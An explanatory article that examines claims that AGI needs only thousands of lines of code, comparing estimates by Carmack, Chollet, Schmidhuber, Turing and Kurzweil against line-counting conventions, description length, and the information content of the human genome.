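# Estimates that artificial general intelligence needs only thousands of lines of code

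## What does a count of lines of code measure?

John Carmack, who co-founded the video-game studio id Software and now runs the AI company Keen Technologies, expects the program for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be "a few tens of thousands of lines of code" (Dallas Innovates, *Exclusive Q&A*). AGI is an AI system that can learn or do roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks people can. A line of code is one line of a program's source code, which is its human-readable text. Several other well-known researchers have made similar estimates, some of them lower.

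For most software, a line count gives a fairly good idea of how much the program does. A payroll system's code spells out the tax rules, so more rules take more code. The code of a modern AI program, however, mostly specifies how the system learns. Its abilities depend on numbers that it learns from data, which no programmer writes. An estimate in lines of code therefore covers only part of the finished system, because it leaves out those numbers.

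### From program text to trained model

Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* includes a short program, in the language Python, that learns to read handwritten digits. It does so with a neural network, which is in effect a long formula full of adjustable numbers. The network takes an image of 28 by 28 pixels as 784 brightness values, feeds them to 30 intermediate units called neurons, and feeds the results to 10 output neurons, one for each digit. Whichever output neuron has the highest value gives the answer. Each layer computes

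$$a' = \sigma(wa + b)$$

where $a$ is the list of values from the layer before, $w$ is a table of multipliers, $b$ is a list of numbers to add, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers call the adjustable numbers in $w$ and $b$ the network's weights, or parameters. This network has 784 × 30 + 30 × 10 multipliers and 40 added numbers, 23,860 in all.

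None of those 23,860 values appears in the program text. When the program starts it fills the tables with random numbers, and at that stage the network can only guess. Then come the training data, 50,000 scanned digits with the correct answer attached to each. The program takes ten images at a time and computes a cost $C$, which is half the average squared distance between the network's outputs and the right ones. A procedure called backpropagation works out how a small change in each weight would change $C$, and the program shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

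$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial C}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This update and backpropagation together form the learning algorithm, the procedure that changes the system in response to data. The program applies the update 5,000 times in each pass through the images and makes 30 passes. In Nielsen's run, the network correctly classified 9,129 of 10,000 unseen test images after one pass and 9,542 at its best.

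Nielsen puts the length of the program at 74 lines, but that count does not determine the network's size or accuracy. The user types in the layer sizes when starting the program. When Nielsen used 100 intermediate neurons instead of 30, the number of weights more than tripled, to 79,510, and accuracy rose to 96.59 percent, with no change to the program text. When he used the original 30 neurons and a learning rate of 100 instead of 3, the same program got about 1,000 images in 10,000 right, which is no better than guessing.

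### Why line counts stretch

Even the figure of 74 lines depends on what Nielsen chose to count. He left out blank lines and comments, which are notes to human readers that the computer skips. With them, the listing is about 140 lines long. He also left out a separate helper program that loads the images, and all of NumPy, the library that does the arithmetic on tables of numbers.

Park (1992), in *Software Size Measurement*, a report for the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes physical lines (the text as it looks on the page) from logical statements (the instructions, however the programmer lays them out). In the language C, a loop that prints a word a hundred times is two logical statements, but it can take up one physical line or four, depending on where the programmer puts the braces. Park's checklist also covers whether to count comments, code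 generated by other programs, code copied from earlier products, libraries, and supporting software outside the main product. Park warns that readers who don't know what was counted, and how, can easily misjudge a reported size by a factor of three or more. Counting customs are loose, but Ron Kenett and Emanuel Baker, in a 2010 book excerpted by Taylor & Francis, say the typical count omits comments and any code used only for testing and debugging.

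The choice of language matters about as much. *microgpt*, a February 2026 post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, presents a program that trains a miniature language model in 200 lines of Python. A commenter on Hacker News translated it into about 400 lines of C++, which ran ten times as fast. Layout also affects the count. Karpathy's file puts eleven small functions on one line each, while the more common Python style would use two lines for each.

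Libraries stretch the count furthest. A framework is a large reusable library on which programmers build short AI programs, and PyTorch is a widely used one. Consider a single operation, the cross-entropy loss, which measures how wrong a network is when it has to choose among several answers. The network gives each answer a score. The operation turns the scores into probabilities, takes the logarithm of the probability that landed on the correct answer, averages over the examples and flips the sign. In Python it looks like this when a programmer writes it out, and then when the programmer leaves it to PyTorch:

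```python
# written out
def cross_entropy(scores, correct):
    log_probs = scores - scores.exp().sum(-1, keepdim=True).log()
    chosen = log_probs[range(len(correct)), correct]
    return -chosen.mean()

loss = cross_entropy(scores, correct)

# as a library call
loss = F.cross_entropy(scores, correct)
```

*What is torch.nn really?*, an official PyTorch tutorial by Howard, makes the same replacement in a small digit-reading program and gets the same loss, 0.0814, before and after. Even the longer version relies on much more code inside PyTorch. Its `exp`, `sum` and `log` are PyTorch routines that work on whole tables at once, and PyTorch records every step so that a one-line command can later run backpropagation. Karpathy, who used no framework, needed about forty lines to implement that command and the arithmetic it relies on. His version handles one number at a time, so it is far slower,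 but the algorithm is the same.

A line count for an AI program is meaningful only if it is clear which code it includes. Usually it covers only the core code, which defines the model and its training procedure, and excludes frameworks, data handling and operations. Carmack made the same distinction when he separated the core logic of current models from the "big framework" underneath.

### Description length

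Mathematicians have a measure that removes most of these accidents. The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. For a programming language $L$ and an object $x$, written as a string of 0s and 1s,

$$K_L(x) = \min \{\, |p| : L(p) = x \,\}$$

where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give some simple cases. Ten thousand 1s in a row have a very short description, since a one-line loop prints them. So do the first million digits of π, random as they look. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Comments, blank lines and generous layout drop out of the measure, because the shortest program contains none.

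The definition still mentions a language, but the choice matters only up to a constant. Suppose the shortest Java program that prints $x$ is $p$. Somebody can write, once and for all, a translator in the language LISP that accepts Java programs and runs them. The translator followed by $p$ is then a LISP program that prints $x$, so the LISP description length of $x$ is at most the Java one plus the length of the translator. The argument also works in the other direction. For any two general-purpose languages, then,

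$$|K_{1}(x) - K_{2}(x)| \le c$$

and $c$ is the same for every $x$, however large.

That guarantee is weaker for a single object. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that the theory deals with growing strings, and that stating the complexity of one particular object does not mean much, since a change of language can shift the figure by $c$. The theorem does not guarantee that $c$ is small. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, quote Andrei Kolmogorov's opinion from 1965. He doubted that anyone could pick the language in a non-arbitrary way, but guessed that reasonable choices would give figures differing by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Python with PyTorch built in counts as another language here, so the code that the framework saves the programmer from writing is included in $c$.

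There is also no general method for computing description length. A working program proves that the shortest one is no longer than it is, and usually nobody can establish more than that. A 10,000-line AGI would show that 10,000 lines are enough, but a failure to write one would show very little about whether more are needed.

A variant of the theory, conditional description length, suits learning systems well. The conditional description length of $x$ given $y$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ when it receives $y$ as input. Let $x$ be Nielsen's trained weights and $y$ the 50,000 images. His 74 lines, together with the settings, the starting point for the random numbers and the NumPy code the program uses, are enough to regenerate the weights from the images, but not without them. A system can therefore have a short program given its training data even if every program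 that produces it without that data is long.

### Forty bytes a line

To compare lines of code with other stores of information, such as DNA, we can convert them to bytes. A workable rate is 40 bytes per line, at one byte (eight bits) per character. At that rate, 10,000 lines take up 0.4 megabytes (MB), 30,000 lines 1.2 MB and a million lines 40 MB. Nielsen's program takes up about 3 kilobytes. His trained weights take up about 190 kilobytes at eight bytes each, and the training images about 39 MB at one byte per pixel.

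The rate is rough and could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction. Karpathy's file, which includes many comments, has about 175 non-blank lines and roughly 9,000 characters, or a little over 50 bytes a line. Code with many short lines, such as lone closing braces, would average less than 40.

Redundancy is a bigger problem, and it makes a line count overstate the information in a program. Nielsen notes in the appendix to *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* that English text carries about one bit of information per letter, although computers normally use eight bits to store each one. If program text is about as predictable as English, a 40-character line holds about 5 bytes of information, and 10,000 lines hold 50 kilobytes rather than 400. The 40-byte rate is best treated as a generous allowance. If Kolmogorov guessed right, the choice of programming language seems to matter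 little at this scale. He thought a gap of 50,000 bits too large to expect, and that is about 150 lines at 40 bytes each.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that AGI needs little code may mean that the learning algorithm is short, that the whole working system is short, or that the program is easy to produce. Evidence for one of these claims often does not support the others.

The claim that the learning algorithm is short is about core code. Nielsen's digit reader is a small example of such an algorithm, and Carmack's estimate is naturally read as making the same claim.

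The claim that the whole working system is short is much stronger than the claim that its core algorithm is short. The whole system includes the frameworks, the code that collects and cleans the data, the tests, the software that delivers answers to users and, on a strict reading, the weights. Karpathy describes his 200 lines as the full algorithmic content of a GPT, the type of language model behind ChatGPT. He then lists what a commercial model adds, from filtering trillions of words of text to spreading the computation over thousands of processors. In his view, these additions make the model work at scale without changing the core algorithm. People who accept all of this could still count anywhere from a few hundred lines to a few million, depending on what they include.

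A short program can still be hard to discover. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, but people watched the planets for thousands of years before anyone wrote it down. Nielsen uses that example to argue that complicated phenomena can have simple explanations, and he admits to a prejudice in favor of a simple algorithm for intelligence. Yet he doubts that anyone will ever find one that takes a thousand lines or fewer. He quotes the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who suggested in the 1980s that some of the developments under debate might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away". If each of those hundred discoveries took a hundred lines of code, together they would take only 10,000 lines.

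Carmack adds that one person could write the program. One person can type 30,000 lines, but whether they could figure out what to write depends on how many discoveries are still missing, which can't be inferred from a line count.

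## Who has made these estimates, and what did they say?

In 1950 Alan Turing estimated how much programming a machine would need to pass for a person in conversation. His paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play the game well. He started from estimates of the brain's capacity ranging from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ digits, favored the low end, and supposed that higher thinking used only a small fraction of it. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ digits.

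He then worked out the labor. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day himself, so some sixty people could finish in fifty years, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". The sum comes out right if nobody takes a day off:

$$60 \times 50 \times 365 \times 1000 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{9}$$

With 250 working days a year, the sixty would produce only 750 million digits, and the job would need eighty people.

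A billion binary digits is 125 MB, or about 3.1 million lines at 40 bytes each. But Turing was thinking of machine instructions, each of which does much less than a line of Python. On the Manchester computer he programmed, one instruction took 20 digits. His daily output of about a thousand digits was therefore about fifty instructions, and the whole job would have taken fifty million.

Turing's billion digits had to hold both what the machine would know and how it would think, and programmers would have had to write all of it. He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He hoped there was so little mechanism that it would be easy to program, and he assumed that the teaching would take about as much work as teaching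 a human child.

Turing gave no number of digits for this "child machine". He wrote that opinions might differ on whether to make it as simple as possible or to build in a complete system of logic. He did not expect the first attempt to be good, and proposed trying one machine after another to see how well each learned. Most of the recent estimates are attempts to say how large a child machine's program would be.

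### Tens of thousands of lines, ten thousand, or five

John Carmack gave his estimate on the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2022. He said that nobody could speak with certainty on such matters, but that he was "not a madman" to think it likely that AGI would take "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions of lines of code". In February 2023 he told Dallas Innovates, a Texas business publication, much the same thing with less hedging, and remarked that some people don't like to hear it. He added that he could back up his belief that one person could write the program.

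For comparison, Carmack put Google's Chrome browser at 20 to 30 million lines and, citing Elon Musk, Twitter at about 20 million. If AGI takes 30,000 lines, those programs are roughly 700 to 1,000 times as long. Carmack said that nobody could type that much in the rest of a lifetime, which is a slight exaggeration. At 40 characters a line and 60 words a minute, 20 million lines would take about 22 years of full-time typing. But typing is a small part of programming, and his contrast still holds.

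His estimate covers only the core code, not the weights. He said that three AI systems of the time, the language model GPT-3, the image generator Imagen and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, each had thousands of lines of source code, so he expected AGI to take perhaps ten times as many. He likened the weights to the connections between neurons in the brain, which may number 100 trillion, and thought a machine could manage with far fewer. He pictured AGI as a small program running at enormous scale, and he took the small size of human DNA as evidence that the brain works this way too.

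On the podcast, Carmack also bet that fewer than six key insights were still missing, each short enough to write on the back of an envelope. In the later interview he said about half a dozen. Six envelopes would hold perhaps a hundred lines, so most of the program he had in mind must be ordinary engineering that turns the ideas into working code and joins them together. He suspected that early versions of the ideas were already in print, some in work from the 1970s to the 1990s that failed because computers were too slow.

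François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, gave a lower figure in March 2026 on the Y Combinator podcast episode *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*. One chapter of the episode is titled "Could AGI Fit in 10,000 Lines of Code?" According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of the conversation, he answered that AGI might be a codebase of under 10,000 lines operating on a large knowledge base. The "might" could be the summary's wording rather than Chollet's, so it doesn't reliably show how confident he was.

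The knowledge base matters because 10,000 lines of code that draw on a vast store of knowledge are very different from 10,000 lines alone. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* describes how such a store works in one of his designs. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, first extracts reusable pieces of problem-solving from massive datasets to build a library. When a new problem arrives, a neural network identifies promising pieces, and a search procedure assembles them into a small program for that problem. The system then adds any useful new piece to the library. If this library is the knowledge base he meant, the 10,000 lines are the code that builds and searches it, while its contents come from data and can grow without limit.

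The smallest figure comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, but its best-known wording is from an interviewer, Lex Fridman. In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, a December 2018 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman said that Schmidhuber had called AGI ultimately simple and that "a pseudocode of a few lines" might describe it. Pseudocode is an informal outline of a program, written for people to read and not for computers to run. Schmidhuber did not dispute the paraphrase, but his reply was about methods that already exist. He said that the theoretically optimal ways of solving problems are "just a few lines of code, it's really true", and that anyone can write down the most successful recurrent neural networks "in five lines of pseudocode".

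A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward from each step to the next. Schmidhuber helped to create one of the most successful, long short-term memory (LSTM), which phones used for speech recognition. Its standard form does fit in five lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f &= \sigma(W_f[x,h] + b_f) \\
i &= \sigma(W_i[x,h] + b_i) \\
o &= \sigma(W_o[x,h] + b_o) \\
c &\leftarrow f \odot c + i \odot \tanh(W_c[x,h] + b_c) \\
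h &\leftarrow o \odot \tanh(c)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x$ is the current input, $h$ the output from the previous step and $c$ the memory. The function $\sigma$ is the one from Nielsen's digit reader, and $\tanh$ is similar but ranges from −1 to 1. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. So $f$ sets how much of the old memory stays, $i$ how much new material is added, and $o$ how much of the memory goes into the output.

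These lines leave out the training procedure that sets the weights, $W$ and $b$. Fridman similarly objected that such pseudocode relies on many layers of abstraction. Schmidhuber agreed at once, saying that everyone in the field builds on matrix multiplication, calculus and other inventions of the past few millennia, and could do nothing without them. He was measuring description length in a language with a lot of mathematics built in, so his five lines and Carmack's tens of thousands could describe programs of much the same size.

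Neither of Schmidhuber's examples is an AGI. By his own account, the optimal methods have too much overhead to be useful for real problems. Recurrent networks are practical, but no one has proved that they will solve every kind of problem. He thought that a theory of the best practical problem solver was still missing, though perhaps only a few small changes away. His claim about AGI is therefore an extrapolation. He expected its code to be short because the code for the best methods so far has been short.

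In 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a larger estimate, calculating from the genome that the brain would take about a million lines of code. Nielsen doubts that anyone will find an algorithm of a thousand lines or fewer. This is compatible with Carmack's figure, and with Chollet's unless "under 10,000" means a thousand or fewer. It conflicts with Schmidhuber's only if a line of pseudocode counts as a line of code.

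### What the program would have to do

The figures are comparable only if the speakers had similar machines in mind. Carmack's long-term goal was what he called universal remote workers, AI systems that could do any job a person does through a computer, but his estimate was for a much earlier program. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he described the first milestone as the equivalent of a toddler with learning disabilities, which could interact with a favorite TV show or video game and learn in a recognizably human way. In Dallas Innovates he added that it would be conscious but unable to do multiplication.

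Carmack thought that once such a system existed, the rest would be "a done deal". Engineers and specialists in child development could teach it. Unlike a schoolteacher, they could restore an earlier saved state if a lesson went badly, or try two curricula on two copies and keep the better one. This is very close to Turing's proposal, which also divided the work between programmer and teacher. The tens of thousands of lines would cover only the system before it was taught.

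Carmack also said that the systems of 2022 turned inputs into outputs but did not keep learning throughout their lives, as animals do. DeepMind's Gato, a single model that could play many Atari games, did not impress him as a general learner because other systems had first learned the games and supplied the examples. Each of those systems had needed a hand-written reward for its game. He wanted a system that could learn an unfamiliar task without anyone writing a score for it. On the podcast, he put the chance of seeing such "signs of life" by about 2030 at 55 to 60 percent. In the later interview, he put it at perhaps 60 percent and added a figure of 95 percent for 2050.

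Chollet uses a narrower definition. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*, the home page of the benchmark he introduced in 2019, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills on unfamiliar tasks. A system could therefore know a great deal and still show little intelligence. The third version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, places an AI system in small video games without instructions. The system has to work out the goal and how the game works, and its score depends on how few actions it takes. Summify reports that people typically master a game in hundreds to thousands of actions.

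This definition makes a short program more plausible. If intelligence is the ability to acquire skills, the skills themselves are not part of it, so Chollet can exclude the knowledge base that holds them from his line count. Someone who thinks general intelligence consists largely of accumulated knowledge could accept his entire design and still count the knowledge base as most of the AGI.

Schmidhuber wanted a machine that learns to solve more and more general problems, including how to improve its own learning algorithm. He had worked on that idea since his 1987 diploma thesis. A program that rewrites itself has no fixed length, so a line count can describe only the version a person wrote. The version that eventually solved most problems might be much longer, and people might never have read it.

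Some people in the industry think that AGI has already arrived. Reece (2026), in *Reaching AGI*, quotes Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who told reporters at the launch of the company's GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 that "for me personally, I do think we're there". Brockman left others to judge for themselves. If he is right, OpenAI's staff could look up the length of an AGI's source code. By Carmack's standard, GPT-6 Astra's code would count as an AGI's code only if the model keeps learning as an animal does. By Chollet's, the model would also have to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as people do.

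### What the speakers were building

Each of the three had a professional stake in the idea. When Carmack spoke to Fridman, he was still advising Meta on virtual reality about a day a week. That same month his AI company, Keen Technologies, raised $20 million, and he left Meta in December to work on it full time. The estimate suits a company of that size, since a small independent lab would have little hope of writing millions of lines of new code. Carmack planned to find the half-dozen missing ideas before spending the $100 million or so that rivals were raising for hardware.

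However, Carmack told Dallas Innovates that his research at Keen probably wouldn't succeed, and that it would be hubris to expect to beat OpenAI, DeepMind and the Chinese labs. His confidence in his estimate seems to come from how he learned the subject. After OpenAI's leaders tried to recruit him, he asked Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, for a reading list. Sutskever gave him about 40 papers and said they covered 90 percent of what mattered. Carmack worked through them all and found that many of the main ideas were fairly simple once he understood them. His experience is decent evidence about the ideas people had already found, but weaker evidence about any still undiscovered.

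Chollet's estimate is tied even more closely to his work. His lab, Ndea, wants to replace the long numerical formulas of neural networks with symbolic models, which are short programs that explain the data. It looks for the shortest such program, on the principle that the shortest description of the data is the most likely to hold for new cases. Someone who expects short programs to work best in general will naturally expect AGI to be one. He put the lab's chance of success at 10 to 15 percent, according to Summify. He measures progress with his own benchmark and expects AGI around 2030, at about the time of the benchmark's sixth or seventh version.

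Schmidhuber co-directed a Swiss AI laboratory, and the examples he gave Fridman came largely from there. He had helped create LSTM, and Markus Hutter had developed one of the optimal problem solvers in Schmidhuber's lab around 2002. But his preference for short programs extends well beyond AI. In the same interview he said that a few lines of code can describe gravity, that the program behind the whole universe may be very simple, and that "beauty is simplicity". His remark about AGI applies this general outlook, and people who don't share it have less reason to accept the remark.

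Having a stake in a claim does not make it false, and the belief may come before the stake, since people who already think AGI will need little code have good reason to start small labs. But the three people share a starting assumption, so their estimates are not independent. None of them had a working AGI whose lines they could count, so the case for their figures rests on the evidence they cite, chiefly the size of the genome and the length of existing AI programs.

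All three agree only that the learning algorithm is short. None says the same of the whole working system, which includes frameworks, weights and data. Carmack alone adds that one person could write the program, which comes close to claiming that it is easy to produce, but he also told his interviewer that nobody yet knew how to reach AGI.

| Who and when | Figure | What it counts | The machine in question | Which claim |
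|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 10⁹ binary digits (125 MB, about 3.1 million lines) | Everything in the machine's store, including what it knows | A machine that plays the imitation game well | Size of the whole working system, which he thought too laborious to write by hand |
| Turing, 1950 | No figure; "rather little mechanism" | The child machine before its education | A machine that people can teach like a child | Short learning algorithm, and a hope that it is easy to program |
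| Kurzweil, 2010 | About a million lines | The brain's design, calculated from the genome | A simulated human brain | Short initial design |
| Schmidhuber, 2018 | "A few lines" (Fridman's paraphrase); five lines of pseudocode for existing networks | The algorithm, with standard mathematics taken as given | An ever more general problem solver that improves its own learning | Short learning algorithm |
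| Carmack, 2022 and 2023 | Tens of thousands of lines (1.2 MB at 30,000) | Core code, without frameworks or weights | A toddler-like learner that people can educate into a remote worker | Short learning algorithm, which one person could write |
| Chollet, 2026 | Under 10,000 lines (under 0.4 MB) | The code that operates on a knowledge base, without the knowledge | A system that learns unfamiliar tasks efficiently | Short learning algorithm |

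## Does the size of the human genome support the estimate?

People who expect AGI to need little code often point to DNA. A baby inherits less than a gigabyte of it, yet grows a brain that can learn to speak and to program computers. Carmack made this argument to Dallas Innovates in a few sentences, which come to the following:

1. All of a person's DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information.
2. The part that specifies the brain is a small slice, "like 40 megabytes", and evolution did not code it tightly.
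3. People are intelligent, so whatever that slice specifies is enough for intelligence.
4. Therefore the program for intelligence is small.

Simple arithmetic supports the gigabyte figure. The 40 MB figure is much less certain, and even if it is right, 40 MB is far more than tens of thousands of lines of code would take up.

### From base pairs to lines

DNA is a chain of units called base pairs, and each unit can take one of four values. Recording one of four values takes two bits. Asimov Press' *How Much Information is in DNA?* puts the human genome at about 3.1 billion base pairs, so

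$$3.1 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 6.2 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} \approx 775 \text{ MB}$$

Everyone carries two copies of the genome, one from each parent, and counting both would double the total to about 1.55 gigabytes. But human genomes are nearly identical. *Hecate* (2026), a paper on a program for compressing genomes, cites an estimate that one person's genome differs from a standard reference by about 20 million base pairs, or 0.6 percent. Listing that many differences takes 5 MB for the base pairs, plus some space for their positions. A person's DNA therefore does hold less than a gigabyte if it is counted as one reference genome plus that person's differences.

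At 40 bytes a line, though, 775 MB is about 19 million lines. That is roughly the length of Twitter's code, which Carmack cited as a program too long for one person to write. The genome as a whole therefore doesn't support the claim that the program would be short, and Carmack's argument depends on how much of the genome he can exclude.

He set aside about 95 percent and gave no source for the 40 MB that remained. One reason to discard DNA is that much of it seems to do nothing. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, and a lungfish presumably doesn't need 40 times as much information to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives a theoretical reason to think much of our DNA is unused. Each generation copies its DNA with some errors, and natural selection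 removes harmful ones only when their carriers leave fewer offspring. Yudkowsky argues that selection among mammals is too weak to maintain three billion bases of useful information, and bets that nearly all the DNA that looks like junk is junk.

The other reason is that some of the useful DNA builds the rest of the body. But Mitchell and Cheney (2024) point out in *The Genomic Code* that most traits depend on a great many genetic variants, and that most variants affect several traits. No stretch of DNA serves only the brain, so any figure for the brain's share is partly a convention. If a tenth of the genome is useful and half of that bears on the brain, the brain's share is 39 MB. Carmack may have reasoned this way, but if the useful part were a twentieth or a fifth of the genome, with still half of it bearing on the brain, the share would be 19 or 78 MB.

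If 40 MB is right, it equals a million lines at 40 bytes a line. That is about 33 times as many as a 30,000-line program and at least 100 times as many as Chollet's estimate. The genome sets only a loose upper limit. To get down to 30,000 lines, Carmack must also assume that about 97 percent of the 40 MB is redundant or unrelated to intelligence.

That premise is not absurd, because the slice has to cover breathing, sleep, hunger and the chemistry that keeps neurons alive, all of which a programmer could skip. But nobody has measured what would be left. Carmack's remark about loose coding helps his case only to the extent that DNA is more loosely coded than source code. If program text is as predictable as English, a line holds about 5 bytes of information and 30,000 lines hold 150 kilobytes. A slice with 40 MB of real information would then have to shrink about 270-fold, not 33-fold.

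### Kurzweil's million lines

Ray Kurzweil started from nearly the same premises in 2010 and arrived at a million lines. *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, by the biologist P. Z. Myers, quotes a report of the calculation. Kurzweil began with 3 billion base pairs, or about 800 MB, and reduced this to 50 MB by removing redundancy. He assigned half of that to the brain and converted the remaining 25 MB into a million lines. This assumes 25 bytes per line, and at 40 bytes the result would be 625,000 lines. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that about a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain.

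Kurzweil counted a smaller part of the genome than Carmack did, but his line count was about 30 times larger because he converted his megabytes into lines and Carmack did not. Carmack's estimate of tens of thousands of lines fit his other comparison, with the thousands of lines in existing AI programs. He used the genome only as a reason to think that such a small number was possible.

Kurzweil described his 50 MB figure as the result of lossless compression, meaning that the original could be recovered exactly, but this would require shrinking the genome sixteenfold. Programs designed for DNA typically compress a human genome from 2 bits per base to about 1.6, which leaves roughly 620 MB. *Hecate* describes the limits on compressing a genome by itself as "rigid and disappointing". Much better ratios are possible when a program stores only the differences from a reference genome, but then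 the size of the reference has to be counted too. Fifty megabytes makes more sense as a guess about how much of the DNA matters biologically, which compression can't determine.

Myers attacked the idea behind the calculation, arguing that the genome does not contain the brain's design. In his view, it contains molecular tools, with conditional logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings, and the brain emerges as hundreds of billions of cells interact. His example was RHEB, a small protein active in the brain. He estimated that its 184 amino acids would come to about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's scheme, but to learn what it does, biologists had to disturb one protein after another and measure how the rest responded. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he wrote. He regarded the whole process of development as the program.

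Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from its DNA. He was arguing against people who thought a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code, and he said the genome showed that the design could not be that complex. He added that the brain is highly repetitive, and a program can repeat a module a billion times with a single loop. By his account, the cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated one about a billion times.

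Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, answered that the amount of information at the start of a process does not limit the complexity of the result if later steps keep adding information. Counting the transistors in an Intel chip, he wrote, is no way to measure how much information went into Microsoft Word. The cortex's repeated neurons also each have their own shape and connections, which the genome does not specify.

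Description length helps to separate what each man got right. Apart from a small overhead for joining the pieces,

$$K(\text{brain}) \le K(\text{genome}) + K(\text{cell}) + K(\text{input})$$

where "cell" means the machinery that turns DNA into an organism, and "input" is everything that arrives from outside or by chance. Kurzweil counted only the genome. Myers was right that this does not limit the total.

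But the additions Myers described are mostly input. People wrote Microsoft Word and loaded it onto the chip, and a brain likewise learns from childhood experience. That experience is training data, which estimates of a learning algorithm's length leave out. The program doesn't need to specify chance variations between neurons either. Nielsen's digit reader also starts from random weights, which take only a line or two of code to generate. Nearly every baby gets a different set of variations and grows up intelligent, so intelligence can't depend on one particular set. As Myers said, copying Kurzweil's own brain would require his set, but building a general intelligence would not.

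Kurzweil therefore had the stronger argument about whether the genome can limit the size of an inherited design. Such a limit does not require DNA to be a blueprint. Myers was right that the limit gives engineers almost no help in finding the design, but Kurzweil did not claim otherwise. Neither estimated how much the cell contributes.

### Wiring rules

The connections in a human brain contain far more information than the genome. Zador assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing the target of every connection takes

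$$10^{14} \times \log_2 10^{11} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

This is about 460 terabytes, some 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Zador calls the mismatch the genomic bottleneck. It does not affect the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons have about 7,000 connections. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate that a table covering every possible pair of the worm's neurons would take about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold 200 million.

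The human genome has to specify the brain's wiring through rules, which can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbors" specifies a grid of any size. A brain needs more complex rules than that, but the genome shows that an enormous network can grow from a comparatively small description. This is consistent with Carmack's picture of a small program running at enormous scale.

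Zador nevertheless disagrees with Carmack that the small description specifies a general learner. He argues that most animal behavior is largely present at birth and does not come from clever learning algorithms. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Different species of deer mice dig differently shaped burrows, and pups raised by another species still dig like their biological parents. Even when animals learn, they build on inherited structure. A rat is born ready to form a map of its surroundings, which it fills in through experience.

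If Zador is right, learning rules take up only part of the genetic information that specifies the brain, which supports the view that a learning algorithm can be short. But humans would then no longer be evidence that such an algorithm is enough, because they also start life with a brain that evolution has already organized. An AGI without that organization would have to get it from its code or its training data.

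### Experiments with artificial genomes

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small description can give a neural network useful abilities before it has any experience. A larger network, called the p-network after "phenotype", did the task, and a smaller one, the g-network, acted as its genome. Each neuron in the p-network had a binary label, and the g-network took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. Running the g-network on every pair produced the whole p-network.

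The researchers trained the p-network briefly on its task, then trained the g-network to reproduce the resulting weights. They used the g-network's imperfect copy as the p-network's next starting point and repeated the cycle, 500 times for the digit-reading network. They judged the method mainly by how well a freshly generated p-network did with no further training.

| Task | Compression | Score before further training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
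|---|---|---|---|
| Reading handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Reading handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting color photographs into ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | Up to about 3,500-fold | Close to the trained level | Trained level |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained level | Trained level |

Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time on either the digits or the photographs. The digit network had 636,010 weights and other adjustable numbers, while the g-networks that reached 94 percent had 1,973 in total. At four bytes each, these take up about 8 kilobytes, as much as 200 lines of code. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy before training fell to chance, so the g-networks had captured which connections mattered, not just the typical range of strengths.

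Later work has applied the idea to networks with memory. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, built such networks from copies of one module and gave them long strings of 0s and 1s. One task was to report whether the sum of the most recent digits was odd or even, for every span up to 40 digits. With 80 neurons in a module, each link between two modules takes 6,400 weights, so training the weights directly meant adjusting more numbers as the tasks grew. A small g-network could generate the links for all the modules, and its size hardly changed with the difficulty of the task. With smaller modules, the generated networks also withstood random disturbances to the links better than the directly trained ones.

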